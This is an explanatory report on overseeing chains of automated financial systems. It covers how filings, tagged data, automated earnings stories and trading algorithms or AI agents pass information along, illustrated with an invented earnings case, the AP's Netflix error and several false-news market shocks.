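# Overseeing automated systems whose outputs other machines act on: financial trading and reporting

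## How reports and trades pass from machine to machine

Programs help companies draft their financial reports and label the figures in them. Other programs convert the reports into signals, trading programs buy or sell on those signals, and further programs react to the resulting prices. The whole sequence can run in under a second, so a mistake in a report can move prices before anyone has read it. Overseeing the chain is harder than overseeing one program because the programs belong to different organisations, and a program that works as designed can still produce output that the next one uses wrongly.

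A producing system is an automated system whose output another system takes in. A consuming system acts on another system's output without a person reading it first. Most systems in finance are both. For example, the service that reads a company report consumes the report and produces a signal, and the trading program consumes the signal and produces an order.

### From filing to price

A company listed in the United States files its reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator, through EDGAR, an online system that makes the filings public. The figures in its quarterly and annual accounts carry tags in XBRL (eXtensible Business Reporting Language), a standard set of labels for financial facts. These tags make the report machine-readable. When a program reads the number 0.42 in a table, for example, it also gets a label that identifies the number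 as earnings per share, along with its currency and the dates of the quarter. The press release that announces the results often comes out before the tagged accounts, and its figures usually carry no such labels, so software has to find them in ordinary sentences and tables.

News and data services extract figures from reports and sell the output as a feed. They also run news analytics, software that converts text into scores, such as how relevant a story is to a company and how good or bad the news sounds. Older products rely on templates and word lists. Newer ones may use a large language model, a program trained on enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next, which can therefore summarise, classify and write.

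The feed goes to trading algorithms, which are programs that set at least one feature of an order, such as its timing, price or size. An order is an instruction to buy or sell a given quantity of a security, either at whatever price the market offers or only at a stated price or better. An AI trading agent has more latitude because it uses a learned model, often a large language model, to choose its own steps towards a goal. Its user can give it an aim and a budget without specifying the method.

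The exchange keeps unfilled orders in an order book, a list of what buyers will pay and what sellers will accept, with the best prices at the top. When a new order arrives, the exchange's computers match it against the best price on the other side and work down the list until they fill the order or run out of acceptable prices. Many of the waiting orders come from market makers, firms that offer both to buy and to sell the same security and earn the small gap between the two prices. Liquidity, the ease of trading a large amount quickly without moving the price much, depends on the orders waiting at that instant, and market makers can withdraw theirs in milliseconds.

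Every trade produces a new price, which the exchange broadcasts and other algorithms receive. A feedback loop forms when a system's action changes the data that it and other systems act on next.

### One earnings release, step by step

The following case is an illustration. The company, the times and the prices are all invented.

Norvale Pumps is about to report its quarterly results. Analysts forecast earnings of $0.80 per share, leaving out one-off costs. Norvale has earned that amount, but it has also closed a factory at a cost of $0.38 per share, so its official figure under the accounting rules is $0.42. The release gives $0.42 in its first table and explains the $0.80 in its fourth paragraph. To keep the example simple, Norvale publishes during trading hours, though companies usually publish outside them.

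| Time | What happens | Where a person could step in |
|---|---|---|
| 09:30:00 | Norvale's finance director approves a release that software drafted from the company's ledgers. | The director has all the time she wants, and could move the $0.80 to the first line. |
| 10:00:00.000 | The release goes out on a newswire and on EDGAR. | Norvale can correct it from now on, but cannot call it back. |
| 10:00:00.120 | A data service's software extracts "earnings per share: 0.42" and scores the text as negative. | An editor could check surprising figures, if the service held them back. |
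| 10:00:00.125 | A trading algorithm compares 0.42 with 0.80, finds a shortfall of 47.5% and sends an order to sell 20,000 shares. | A trader could look first, if the firm made large surprises wait for approval. |
| 10:00:00.126 | The exchange matches the order. The price goes from $50.00 to $49.70. | Nobody. |
| 10:00:00.140 | Market makers' algorithms cancel their offers to buy, then quote lower prices for fewer shares. | Nobody, in the time available. |
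| 10:00:02 | Algorithms that never took in the release have sold because the price was falling. It reaches $48.00. | Nobody; only an automatic limit or halt is fast enough. |
| 10:00:25 | A trader notices an alert and shuts the first algorithm off. | This is the first human act since publication. |
| 10:02:00 | An analyst reads the fourth paragraph. Buyers return. | Anyone who reads the release. |
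| 10:06:00 | The price is back at $49.90. | |

The step at 10:00:00.126 shows how liquidity affects price. Suppose buyers were waiting for 3,000 shares at $50.00, 5,000 at $49.95, 4,000 at $49.85 and 8,000 at $49.70. The order to sell 20,000 shares uses up all of these bids, at an average price of about $49.84. If buyers had wanted fewer shares at each price, the same order would have reached lower bids and left a lower price for the next algorithm to react to.

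People have time to intervene before 10:00:00 and again from about 10:00:25. In between, they can intervene only if someone decided in advance that certain cases should wait. The trading firm could set such a rule, for example for any surprise above 30%, but it has a good reason not to, because when the bad news is real, a firm that pauses to read it sells after everyone else, at a worse price. Similarly, a data service that holds a figure back for an editor loses its customers to a faster service.

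### Why approving each system separately is not enough

If an examiner had tested every system in the example the day before, all of them would have passed. The drafting software wrote a true report. The data service extracted the correct number, and an accuracy test over thousands of releases would count Norvale's as a success. The trading algorithm sold on a large shortfall, as its designers intended, and its order was of ordinary size. The market makers' algorithms stepped back from one-sided selling, which is prudent. Yet Norvale, whose results matched the forecast, lost 4% of its market value for a few minutes, and anyone who sold at $48.00 took a real loss.

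The fault lies in the connection between two systems. The data service guarantees that the number is Norvale's official earnings per share, but the trading algorithm works properly only if that number follows the same definition as the forecast beside it. Connecting them is safe only if the guarantee ensures that the definitions match, and here it doesn't. Approving the service establishes the guarantee, and approving the algorithm establishes that it behaves sensibly when the definitions match. Neither approval covers whether they do match, and quite possibly neither company's staff is responsible for checking.

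The further fall, from $49.70 to $48.00, has a different cause, and a better definition of earnings would not generally prevent such falls. An algorithm that sells when the price is falling may be harmless on its own. A developer who tests it on past prices will probably find nothing wrong, because recorded prices do not respond to its sales. But when many such algorithms trade in one market, each one's sales push the price down and prompt the others to sell. This happened in the 2010 Flash Crash, when American share prices plunged and largely recovered in little more than half an hour.

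A defender of separate approval could answer that the examiner's standard was too low, and that the chain would be safe if developers had to show that every system acting on another's output can cope with misleading input. This would have helped with Norvale, since the algorithm could have looked for the adjusted figure as well. It is also the cheapest form of oversight and the one that most clearly puts somebody in charge of each system. But it requires each developer to foresee every way a correct number can mislead, and it does little about the feedback loop, because no trading firm can inspect its rivals' algorithms or know how many of them will sell at the same moment.

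Regulators have begun to describe the problem in similar terms. In the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, the Financial Policy Committee, which watches for risks to the British financial system as a whole, says recent incidents have illustrated how hard it is to control both individual AI agents and the interactions among several of them. The committee also says shared technologies and providers are tying financial firms more closely together. These remarks concern AI agents and operational risk in general, so they support the reasoning above but are not evidence that AI agents have disrupted trading.

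### Where oversight can act

Oversight at the producer means checking a report or signal before it is sent out. People have the most time at this stage, hours or days for a company's accounts, but they know the least about the consequences. Norvale's finance director, for example, cannot tell which algorithms will read her release or what they will compare it with.

The consuming firm knows what its own system will do with an input, so it can limit the damage whatever the input contains. It can cap the size of orders, make unusual cases wait for a person, and fit a kill switch, which cancels a system's open orders and stops it from sending more. It can also use pre-trade controls, which are automatic checks that an order must pass before it reaches the exchange. These checks catch only orders that look wrong, and in Norvale's case the order to sell 20,000 shares looked normal.

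Oversight of the handover between the two concerns who issued the data, whether anyone has altered it, whether a second source confirms it, and whether both sides mean the same thing by a term such as "earnings". When the sender is an AI agent, the receiver also has to know what the agent may do. The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms* describes guidance on this from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the British conduct regulator. Under the guidance, firms should work out how to establish that they are dealing with a customer's agent, what consents are in place and what the agent is allowed to do. The guidance leaves the method to the firms. It covers agents that deal with a firm on a customer's behalf, so it would not have applied to the feed between Norvale's data service and the trading algorithm.

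Exchanges and regulators can see all firms' orders together, which no single firm can. An exchange can halt trading in a share under set rules without knowing which system went wrong. But it acts last, after prices have moved, and has so little time that the halt must also be automatic. Regulators work more slowly and depend on firms to tell them what happened. According to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), the FCA has confirmed that its rules on reporting major incidents will extend to significant AI failures and near-misses. A Norvale-type event, in which every system worked and the price recovered, might count as neither unless near-misses are defined broadly.

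None of this requires a person to approve every action. HK01's *代理型AI席捲金融業* reports that Hong Kong's securities regulator wants controls in proportion to a system's permissions and potential impact, and does not demand human sign-off on each output.

### How much autonomy firms and customers give their agents

The best recent figures on financial firms come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey that the Bank ran jointly with the FCA and published on 26 October. It drew responses from 196 firms, including banks, insurers and investment firms. The questions about agents went only to the 105 that completed the full version. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) breaks down their answers, and since one firm can run several kinds of agent, the shares overlap:

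| What the agents may do | Share of the 105 firms |
|---|---|
| Support decisions that people make | 80% |
| Execute actions within predefined rules | 46% |
| Act, with human approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Start and execute actions with limited real-time human involvement | 2% |

The last row amounts to about two firms. Trading is an even rarer use than the second row might suggest, because the most common agents help with office work and coding. No more than 9% of firms expected to use agents to execute trades, start payments or approve outcomes for customers, even counting plans for the coming year. The big trading houses seem similarly cautious. *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), from the Chinese news portal Phoenix (凤凰网), cites a Financial Times report that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI make trading decisions by itself.

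The 2% refers to AI agents with broad autonomy, so it does not imply that people approve most trades. The algorithm that sold Norvale's shares needs only a subtraction and a threshold, not a learned model, and programs like it send orders without anyone approving each one. The 46% is more relevant to the chain, because an agent that executes actions within fixed rules can be a consuming system in the full sense.

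The survey relies on firms' descriptions of themselves, and Legal 500 notes that the results cover only the participants, not the whole sector. The share of all respondents using AI rose from 75% in 2024 to 86%, but the mix of firms and the questions changed in between. The percentages also count each firm equally. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) puts the ten largest users' share of all reported AI systems at 43%, so a policy change at two or three of those firms could matter more than a shift of several points in the table. HK01 reports that a Hong Kong survey of 20 large institutions and their 78 licensed affiliates, conducted in July and August 2026, found only 30% using agentic AI, in part for trading-related work, and another 25% running pilots. Some of the gap with Britain's 80% probably comes from who answered and what they counted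 as an agent.

Other answers bear on whether firms could spot a bad fit between systems. Outside suppliers provide 53% of the AI systems that British firms rate as highly material. For these, Legal 500 reports that 81% of firms rely on the vendor's assurances and on contract terms, and 凤凰网 adds that only 24% claim a deep understanding of the third-party systems they use. According to DIGIT, only around half of the full-survey firms reported ongoing monitoring. A firm that relies on its supplier's approval without understanding the system well would struggle to say what the system assumes about its inputs.

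Private investors have gone further than the institutions in one respect, though with small sums. In May 2026 the American broker Robinhood began to let customers connect their own AI agents to its platform. According to The Information, the agent trades a set amount of money in a dedicated account, and no human approves each transaction. Robinhood (2026) said in its results of 29 July that nearly 100,000 customers had opened such accounts, which held over $100 million, or roughly $1,000 each. Robinhood (2026) announced that the number was over 150,000 by 29 September, and TradingPedia's *Robinhood Rallies on AI Agents and 24/7 Trading Shift* (2026) gives the same figure. That is about 0.5% of the 28.4 million funded customers the broker had at the end of June, and some customers who opened an account may never have let an agent trade.

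TradingPedia also reports that these agents make nearly 30 million tool queries a day, about 200 per account, though a query may not lead to an order. At the September event, Robinhood added its own agents to the app. It also added a marketplace where 11 outside providers, including Nasdaq, offer research and analytics for agents to use, at $5 to $30 a month. A customer's agent can now trade on a professional data service's output without anyone reading it first, much as the algorithm did with Norvale's earnings.

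## How automated reports are written, checked and adapted to machine readers

News agencies use software to turn a company's results into short articles, and companies use software to label the figures in their accounts so that other programs can extract them. In both cases somebody has to choose the right number and attach the right meaning to it, but most automatic checks test only whether the output has the right form. Companies can also find out which wording scores well with the programs that process their filings, and there is good evidence that they have changed how they write in response.

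### From a feed of figures to an earnings story

The Associated Press (AP), an American news agency, began to automate its stories on company earnings in 2014. The system is old, but the people who built it described it in unusual detail. Nieman Reports' *Automation in the Newsroom*, published in 2015, explains that the AP used Wordsmith, a program from the North Carolina company Automated Insights. Wordsmith fills in sentence patterns under fixed rules and involves no language model. A story takes shape in five steps:

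1. Human analysts at Zacks Investment Research, a data company, go through the press release, SEC data and share prices, and enter the figures that the AP has asked for into a feed.
2. Wordsmith compares the earnings with those of the same quarter a year earlier and with the average forecast. AP editors have set in advance how wide a gap counts as large.
3. The result determines the storyline, including whether a missed forecast goes into the headline.
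4. The program picks words from an approved list, partly at random. "Misses" comes up more often than "falls short of".
5. It adds a note that software generated the story from Zacks data, and the story goes out. If Zacks sends more figures later, the program writes a new version.

Nieman Reports annotates an automated AP story about the delivery company FedEx, which lost $3.16 per share in the quarter but earned $2.66 excluding one-off costs. Analysts had forecast $2.70. The program compared $2.66 with $2.70 and correctly reported a miss. The Norvale algorithm got this comparison wrong. Here the feed carried both the official and the adjusted figure, and the AP's rules specified which one to compare with the forecast. The program could not explain the results. In a separate story, an AP reporter attributed the weak revenue to lower fuel surcharges, a strong dollar and a change in pension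 accounting.

Before automation, the AP aimed to publish 130 words within 15 to 20 minutes of a press release. Wordsmith could produce up to 500 words within a minute of receiving the data. The AP's output grew from about 300 stories a quarter to 3,500 in 2015. IR Impact's *How automated financial news is changing quarterly earnings coverage* (2018) gives 4,700 for the first quarter of 2018. By then, Dow Jones, Bloomberg and Reuters had also tried automated financial journalism.

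AP editors read every draft in the first quarter of operation, then let most stories go out unread. According to Nieman Reports, staff always added their own reporting on 80 companies and reviewed the stories on another 220, together about 9% of the 3,500 companies covered. *How computers are now writing business news stories* (Armstrong, 2016) gives slightly larger groups, of about 100 and 250 to 300 companies. Editors therefore focus on the companies that matter to most readers. Many other people also follow those companies and could catch mistakes, so a mistake about a small company is probably more likely to go uncorrected.

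Philana Patterson, the AP editor who helped set the rules, told Nieman Reports that the error rate had fallen since automation and that only two published errors came from the algorithm. She declined to give exact figures, so outsiders cannot check the decline, but it is plausible because tired reporters also mix up revenue and income.

### How a filing gets its tags, and what the checks miss

A company's accounts go through a different process. XBRL relies on a taxonomy, a published dictionary of labels with a definition for each. Suppose that Norvale wants to tag the $0.42 in its quarterly accounts. Its staff or their software must supply four things:

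- The concept. Here it is diluted earnings per share, which allows for shares that the company may still have to issue, for instance to employees with stock options.
- The context, meaning the company, the quarter, and whether the figure covers the whole business or one division.
- The unit, which is dollars per share.
- The scale and sign, so that "26" in a table headed "in millions" becomes 26,000,000 and a loss becomes a negative number.

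The tags sit inside the web page that people read. If no tag in the dictionary fits, the company can define its own, but programs then can't match it with a tag used by other companies.

Validation software applies rules to the tagged file. Many rules concern form, such as whether a required label is present and whether the unit suits the concept. Others use arithmetic. The file can state that one figure is the total of several others, and the software then tests whether

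total = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

within a margin for rounding. Each x is a component, and its weight w is +1 if the component adds to the total and −1 if it reduces it. With revenue of $90 million and costs of $60 million, a gross profit of $33 million fails the test. A failed sum often produces a warning and not a refusal, since rounding and unusual layouts can also upset the addition.

| Mistake in Norvale's report | Do form and addition checks catch it? |
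|---|---|
| The file has no tag for the end of the reporting period | Yes |
| Gross profit does not equal revenue minus costs | Yes, if the file declares the relation |
| The unit of earnings per share is dollars, not dollars per share | Yes |
| All dollar amounts in one statement are a thousand times too large | No |
| Basic earnings per share carry the label for diluted earnings | No |
| A trading program compares the correct $0.42 with a forecast of $0.80 | No |

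The scale mistake passes because the totals still add up when every figure is multiplied by a thousand. A comparison with last year's accounts would reveal it. The wrong label is harder to find because basic and diluted earnings per share often differ by only a cent or two, so either number looks plausible under either label. In the last row, the filing contains no error. SEC rules keep adjusted figures such as Norvale's $0.80 out of the financial statements, so the tagged accounts contain no number that matches the analysts' definition. Better tagging of the accounts would not fix this mismatch, and a program that validates filings cannot detect it because it does not process the forecast.

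### The Netflix share split

The AP's system made this last kind of mistake in July 2015. In a seven-for-one share split, a company gives its shareholders six new shares for every one they own. The total value of their shares doesn't change, but the share price and the earnings per share both fall to a seventh. Netflix (2015) announced such a split on 23 June, with trading at the new price to begin on 15 July. It also published its second-quarter results on 15 July.

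The AP's automated story compared Netflix's earnings of 6 cents per new share with analysts' forecast of 32 cents per old share. Splinter's *Did a robot reporter screw up the AP's Netflix earnings story?* reports that the story ran under a headline about missed forecasts and that outlets including the Los Angeles Times and CNBC carried it. Business Insider's *Humans* quotes the story's claim, also false, that Netflix shares had fallen 71% since the start of the year.

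| | In the AP's story | With both figures on the new basis |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings against forecast | 6 cents against 32 cents, a miss | 6 cents against about 4.6 cents, a beat |
| Share price since January | Down 71% | Up about 103% |

Both figures can be corrected by accounting for the split, which turned each old share into seven. The forecast of 32 cents per old share becomes 4.6 cents per new share. A 71% fall leaves each new share at 29% of the old January price, so seven new shares were worth 2.03 times as much as one old share in January (0.29 × 7). Fortune (2015) used a forecast of 28 cents per old share, or 4 cents per new one, and also concluded that Netflix had done better than expected.

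A check on units and missing fields would not have caught the error, because 6 cents and 32 cents are both valid values for earnings per share. Nieman Reports traces the mistake to the data that Wordsmith received, which did not account for the split, and adds that Wordsmith had no automatic warning for odd results. Even a crude warning would have been enough, such as one that held back any story in which a share price had fallen by more than half. The AP could also have divided the quarter's profit of $26.3 million by 6 cents, which gives about 438 million shares, seven times the number before the split. Some stories would have had to wait for an editor, but not many, because few companies lose half their value in a quarter.

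The AP corrected the story through the same procedure it used for stories by human reporters. Splinter found that most sites, including the Los Angeles Times and CNBC, had replaced their copies, but Nieman Reports said uncorrected versions stayed online because the AP's customers republish its stories. This problem matters more when the customer is a program, because a trading system that sold on a falsely reported earnings miss benefits from the correction only if the correction identifies the original story and the system has a rule for reversing the sale.

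Lou Ferrara, then an AP vice president, told Splinter that if wrong numbers had come in, it was no different from a human error. He was right that people get share splits wrong too. Liedtke's *Correction* amends a story an AP reporter wrote about Netflix the same day, which wrongly placed the split in the previous week. But that error did not make a good quarter look bad, and a reporter who knew that Netflix shares had soared would probably not have written that they were down 71%.

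The false headline seems to have done little damage in the market. Netflix shares rose more than 10% after the results, according to Business Insider, and large investors had the company's own figures. The outcome could have been different for a company that few people follow. Research on the AP's stories gives some idea of how many investors react to them.

### What automated stories do to trading

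Three accounting researchers, Elizabeth Blankespoor, Ed deHaan and Christina Zhu, measured how the AP's automated stories affected trading. The effect of an article is usually hard to separate from that of the event it reports. Simmons (2017) explains in an article for Stanford's business school that the AP's switch to software made this easier, because the AP began to cover thousands of companies when coverage became cheap, though they were no more newsworthy than before. The AP also added the companies in stages, so the researchers could use a method called difference-in-differences, comparing the change in trading at newly covered companies with the change at companies not yet covered. For example, if trading around earnings announcements had risen by 12% in the first group and 5% in the second, they would have attributed about 7 percentage points of the rise to the stories.

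The study found that trading in the two days after an earnings announcement rose by 11% on average once automated coverage began. Market depth, the number of shares investors can trade without moving the price, also rose. The automated stories had no measurable effect on how quickly prices reached their new level. The Foster School of Business's *I, Robot Journalist* describes the sample as 2,268 companies with a median market value of $250 million, observed from early 2012 to late 2015.

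That last result fits the timing, since the stories appeared a few hours after the press release and contained nothing new, while professional investors had the figures within seconds. Wordsmith's one minute starts when the data arrives, so the manual work at Zacks probably explains most of the delay. The researchers think the extra trading came mostly from private investors who noticed a company they would otherwise have missed. They inferred this from the pattern of trades because they could not see who read the stories.

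The 11% estimate is less certain than it looks. Nieman Lab's *The AP's automated coverage of the stock market increases trading* (2016) reported about 38% from an earlier version of the same study, and the number of companies also changed between versions. Talking Biz News points out that the study does not compare automated articles with similar ones by human writers. It therefore measures the effect of coverage in general, and human-written articles might have had the same effect. The researchers did not study false stories either. Still, if accurate articles with no new information increase trading by 11%, a false report about a small company would presumably lead some private investors to trade on it too.

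### Companies that write for machines

A company that knows how programs will process its report can write it to suit them. In *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening?*, Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2020) looked for this practice in 324,607 annual and quarterly reports from 2004 to 2016.

They first needed to know which companies could expect machine readers. The SEC used to publish a log of every download from EDGAR with a partly masked internet address. Cao and colleagues counted an address as a machine if it downloaded the filings of more than 50 companies in one day, and added the visitors that the log itself identified as automated crawlers. For each new filing they then calculated

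M = ln(average machine downloads of the company's earlier filings),

counting downloads in the first week after publication, for filings made between 390 and 30 days before. The measure uses only the past, so the wording of the new filing cannot affect it. Machine downloads rose from about 361,000 in 2003 to 165 million in 2016, when they made up 78% of the total. A download does not prove that anyone analysed the text, but the likely users are the right ones. Five of the ten heaviest machine downloaders among investment institutions were well-known quantitative hedge funds, including Renaissance and Two Sigma.

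Companies with more machine readers produced filings that were easier for software to process. Cao and colleagues scored each filing on five features, including whether software can separate the tables from the text and whether the filing avoids sending readers to outside exhibits. An increase of one standard deviation (the typical spread of a measure) in machine readership was associated with a rise of up to 0.24 standard deviations in this score. Downloads by people showed no such link, which is some evidence that the measure of machine readership does not just pick out popular companies.

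The more interesting test concerns tone. Many programs judge tone by counting words on a list. An older list from Harvard, made for general English, classes words such as "liability" as negative, although in accounts they are routine. In 2011 the finance scholars Tim Loughran and Bill McDonald published a list made for financial documents, and it became the leading one for software. If companies softened their language for human readers, words on both lists should have become rarer. If they did it for programs, the change should have affected the new list only, begun after 2011, and been strongest where M was high. The model was, in simplified form,

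N = β₁(M × Post) + β₂M + controls + company effect + year effect.

N is the number of negative words per hundred. Post equals 1 for filings from 2012 onwards and 0 for those before 2011, and the study excludes 2011. The coefficient β₁ measures how much more strongly companies with many machine readers avoided negative words once the list was public.

For words on the Loughran-McDonald list, β₁ was negative. An increase of one standard deviation in M was associated with about 0.1 fewer negative words per hundred, against an average of 1.63, or about 10 fewer out of 163 in a report of 10,000 words. Words on the Harvard list did not become rarer at companies with higher M. Until 2011, the use of one list relative to the other followed the same trend at companies with many machine readers and at companies with few, and the two groups diverged only afterwards. A person could easily overlook a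 difference of ten words in a long report, but it can move a company up a ranking that a program makes from thousands of reports.

The same companies cut back on words that Loughran and McDonald had listed as litigious, uncertain, or too strong or too weak in their commitment. Cao and colleagues also ran 43,462 recordings of earnings calls through voice-analysis software. Managers sounded more positive at companies with more machine readers. An increase of one standard deviation in M went with an increase of 0.28 standard deviations in how positive they sounded, after allowing for how good the earnings were. The voice result is weaker evidence that managers adapted to machines, because it does not rest on a dated change like the one in 2011.

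There are some reasons to doubt the word study. The words whose use fell most included "restatement", "misstatement" and "restructuring", and companies may have had fewer of these to report after the financial crisis. Comparing companies removes this problem only if such events became rarer at the same rate in both groups. The Loughran-McDonald paper had also been online since 2009, which makes it less clear when companies could have started reacting to it, though it had only ten citations before 2011. The figures above come from a 2022 revision that the National Bureau of Economic Research circulated without peer review. Even so, ordinary good news would have reduced the use of negative words on both lists, and a change in only one is hard to explain unless companies were adapting to machine readers.

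The result does not mean that the companies lied. If a word list counts "declined" as negative and "lower" as neutral, a company can truthfully write that sales were 8% lower without using a word the list counts as negative. Clearer tables benefit everyone, but a problem arises when software treats the absence of a negative word as information about the business.

Programs that rely on language models are harder to game by counting words, since no public word list determines their scores. But a company can run a draft through a model and revise it until the score improves, without needing to understand why one version does better. Cao and colleagues mention anecdotal reports that investor-relations departments were already testing drafts on algorithmic systems. Their data end in 2016, so they cannot show how common this has become with language models or how well it works.

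### Whether machine reading makes prices better

Machine reading also has clear benefits. Cao and colleagues found that when M was one standard deviation higher, the first profitable trade after a filing came 13 to 22 seconds sooner. The gap between buying and selling prices also widened, by about 19% of its median. Market makers widen it when they fear that others know more than they do, so the quickest readers apparently gained at the expense of everyone else.

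Barbopoulos, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Market Efficiency When Machines Access Information*, asked whether prices also settle sooner over days and weeks. They studied 8-K filings, the reports in which American companies disclose important events such as a merger or the departure of a chief executive, from 2003 to 2016. Their measure of delay is

PI(2, T) = |CAR(0, T) − CAR(0, 1)|.

CAR is cumulative abnormal return, the share's gain or loss beyond what general market movements would predict. Day 0 is the day of the filing. Suppose a share's CAR is 5% after day 1 and 8% after day 20. The delayed movement is then 3 percentage points, and it would also be 3 points if the CAR fell to 2% instead.

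Automated visits as a whole made no significant difference, but visits from rented cloud computers, which made up 62% of automated traffic by 2016, did. An increase in cloud visits from the lower quartile to the upper (from none to about 30) was associated with a fall of almost 13% in delayed movement over 20 days. More visits by people were associated with more delay. This may be weak evidence about people's skill, since people are drawn to filings that are already confusing or dramatic.

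To get better evidence of cause and effect, Barbopoulos and colleagues studied 55 unplanned outages at cloud providers that overlapped with trading days. An outage at Amazon's data centre is unrelated to the content of a company's filing, so if prices settle more slowly on such days, the loss of cloud services is the likely reason. Delayed price movement did increase, most clearly over the first ten days. But an outage also disrupts news services, analytics and some trading systems, so they claim only that cloud services as a whole speed up the adjustment. The outages reduced cloud visits by only about 6%, a small disturbance for estimating the value of the whole system.

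The advantage was largest for filings full of numbers and for bad news, but smaller for narrative that needs interpretation. Software from before 2017 handled difficult prose poorly, but current language models may well do better.

These findings are compatible with those of Cao and colleagues, because a price can settle quickly at the wrong level. If many programs misjudge a softened report in the same way and nobody notices for a month, PI is low and the market looks efficient. The measure also starts too late to capture a case like Norvale's, where the price fell and recovered within minutes. It supports the claim that machine reading gets information into prices sooner, but it does not test whether the programs read correctly.

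### Monitors that share a reader's weakness

Suppose a trading firm uses one program to judge filings with the Loughran-McDonald word list and a second program to check the first. If the second uses the same list, the two will agree on every filing, including those that a company has reworded to suit the list. Their agreement shows that both programs counted correctly, but it provides no evidence about the company's business.

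A weaker monitor can be more useful if it fails on different filings. In an invented example, a firm's program misses 20 of 100 reports that soften bad news. A monitor that works the same way catches none of those 20, while one that misses 30% of such reports, for unrelated reasons, catches about 14. In practice, two programs rarely fail for wholly unrelated reasons, particularly if their developers trained them on similar text. A different method also has drawbacks. The Harvard list is independent of the newer one, but Loughran and McDonald found that nearly three quarters of its negative words are not negative in finance, so it would raise a great many false alarms.

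The Netflix story had the same weakness in its data. A second program that took its forecast from the same feed would have wrongly confirmed that Netflix had missed it. Checking Netflix's announcement of the split, which had been public for three weeks, would have exposed the error. A digital signature on the filing would not have helped, since nobody had forged anything.

The most promising way to check a filing's tone is probably to compare it with the tagged accounts. If sales and profit have both fallen sharply while the wording has become more cheerful, the monitor can pass the filing to a person. Companies would learn about this check too and adapt where they could. But replacing "declined" with "lower", which is easy and breaks no rule, would not get them past it. They would have to change the figures, which auditors examine and which executives can go to prison for falsifying.

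## How false reports become trades, and how a system can check its sources

A false report costs investors money once somebody trades on it, which took only minutes in four well-known cases. The causes were an old article, a hacked account, a typing error and a garbled quotation, so no single check would have stopped all four reports. The evidence that algorithms traded on them is weaker than retellings often suggest.

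### A bankruptcy story from 2002

In December 2002 the Chicago Tribune reported that the parent company of United Airlines had filed for bankruptcy. On Sunday 7 September 2008 the article turned up among the most-viewed business stories on the website of the Sun-Sentinel, a Florida newspaper, apparently without a date, and a Google News program indexed it. Carvalho, Klagge and Moench (2009), in *The Persistent Effects of a False News Shock*, pieced together the next day from press reports:

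| Time on 8 September | What happened | United's share price |
|---|---|---|
| About 10:53 | An employee of a financial information company posts a summary and a link on Bloomberg's professional service. | $11.85 |
| About 10:57 | The price starts to fall sharply. | |
| 11:00 | The price reaches its low, 76% below Friday's close. | $3.00 |
| About 11:03 | A headline citing the article appears on Bloomberg News terminals. | |
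| About 11:07 | The Nasdaq exchange halts trading in the shares. | About $8 |
| 11:16 | Bloomberg publishes United's denial. | Halted |
| 12:30 | Trading resumes. | About $11.25 |
| Close | United ends the day down 11.2%. | $10.92 |

Indexing is the best-documented automated step. A person then found the article and passed it on. Techdirt's *United Airlines Shares Plummet 75% On Misinformation; Blame Game Begins* (2008) names that person's employer as Income Securities Advisors. According to Schaper, reporting for the American broadcaster NPR, the firm insisted that Google had dated the story 8 September 2008, and a Tribune spokesman replied that the contents clearly belonged to 2002.

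It is much less clear who sold. Four minutes passed between the post and the fall, which is long enough for a person to read a summary and place an order. Carvalho and colleagues cite a study by Lei and Li, which found that investors traded more often during the sharp moves but not in larger amounts. Either trading programs or frightened people could produce that pattern. The price had recovered more than half of its fall by the time trading was halted, nine minutes before the denial, so some buyers had either spotted the mistake or decided that $3 was cheap anyway.

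The correction did not end the matter. To estimate how United's shares would have moved without the false story, Carvalho and colleagues used the model

r_U − r = c + β_M(r_M − r) + β_A(r_A − r) + β_O(r_O − r) + e.

r_U is the return on United's shares, r the return on a safe investment, r_M the return on the American stock market, r_A the return on airline shares worldwide and r_O the return on crude oil. Each β measures how strongly United's shares usually followed the market, airline shares or oil, estimated from trading in the six months before the event, and c is a constant. The last term, e, is whatever remains, including the effect of news about United alone. Setting e to zero from 8 September onwards gives the path that the price would probably have taken.

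For the rest of that week the actual price averaged 19% below this path, and it returned to it only on the seventh trading day. Carvalho and colleagues considered poor liquidity, investors' distrust of news about United, and the airline's links to the banks failing that month as explanations, but the data supported none of them. The model accounts for only about 40% of the usual variation in United's returns, and any other bad news about the airline that week would also be included in e. But four other US airlines, about which nobody had published anything false, fell by 26% to 32% at their lowest and also took days to recover. At the closing prices on 8 September, the five companies together had lost over $500 million in value.

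### A hacked account and an extra zero

Shortly after 1 p.m. on 23 April 2013, hackers who had taken over the Associated Press's Twitter account posted a false report of two explosions at the White House and an injury to President Obama. According to The Trade, a magazine about institutional investing, the Dow Jones index fell by 145 points, or 1%, within minutes and had recovered four minutes later. Reuters estimated that the fall briefly took $136.5 billion off the value of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, according to KQED. The Daily Herald reports that prices dropped for about two minutes and began to climb again after the AP announced that its account had been hijacked.

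In *Tweet Retreat*, Gandel (2013) recalls that the futurist Jamais Cascio had predicted such a crash a little less than a year earlier. In his scenario, hackers would post a fake story on a major news site and automated Twitter accounts would spread it. Many analysts blamed high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, but R&D World, describing a study of the event, says that nobody knows for sure what caused the fall. Some programs did scan Twitter for traders at the time, though the Daily Herald quotes one news service that kept Twitter out of its feeds because of the noise. Plenty of people could also have sold because of the message, which was short and alarming and was reposted 4,000 times in under five minutes. Most likely, some traders or programs reacted to the message and others to the falling prices, but the public evidence does not show the proportions.

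A false report can come from the company itself. On 13 February 2024, the American ride-hailing company Lyft announced that it expected its profit margin to grow by 500 basis points (five percentage points) during the year. The true forecast was 50 basis points (half a percentage point). Fortune (2024) reports that the shares rose 67% in after-hours trading, and that Lyft's finance chief corrected the figure on a call with analysts less than an hour after the release. The company blamed a clerical error.

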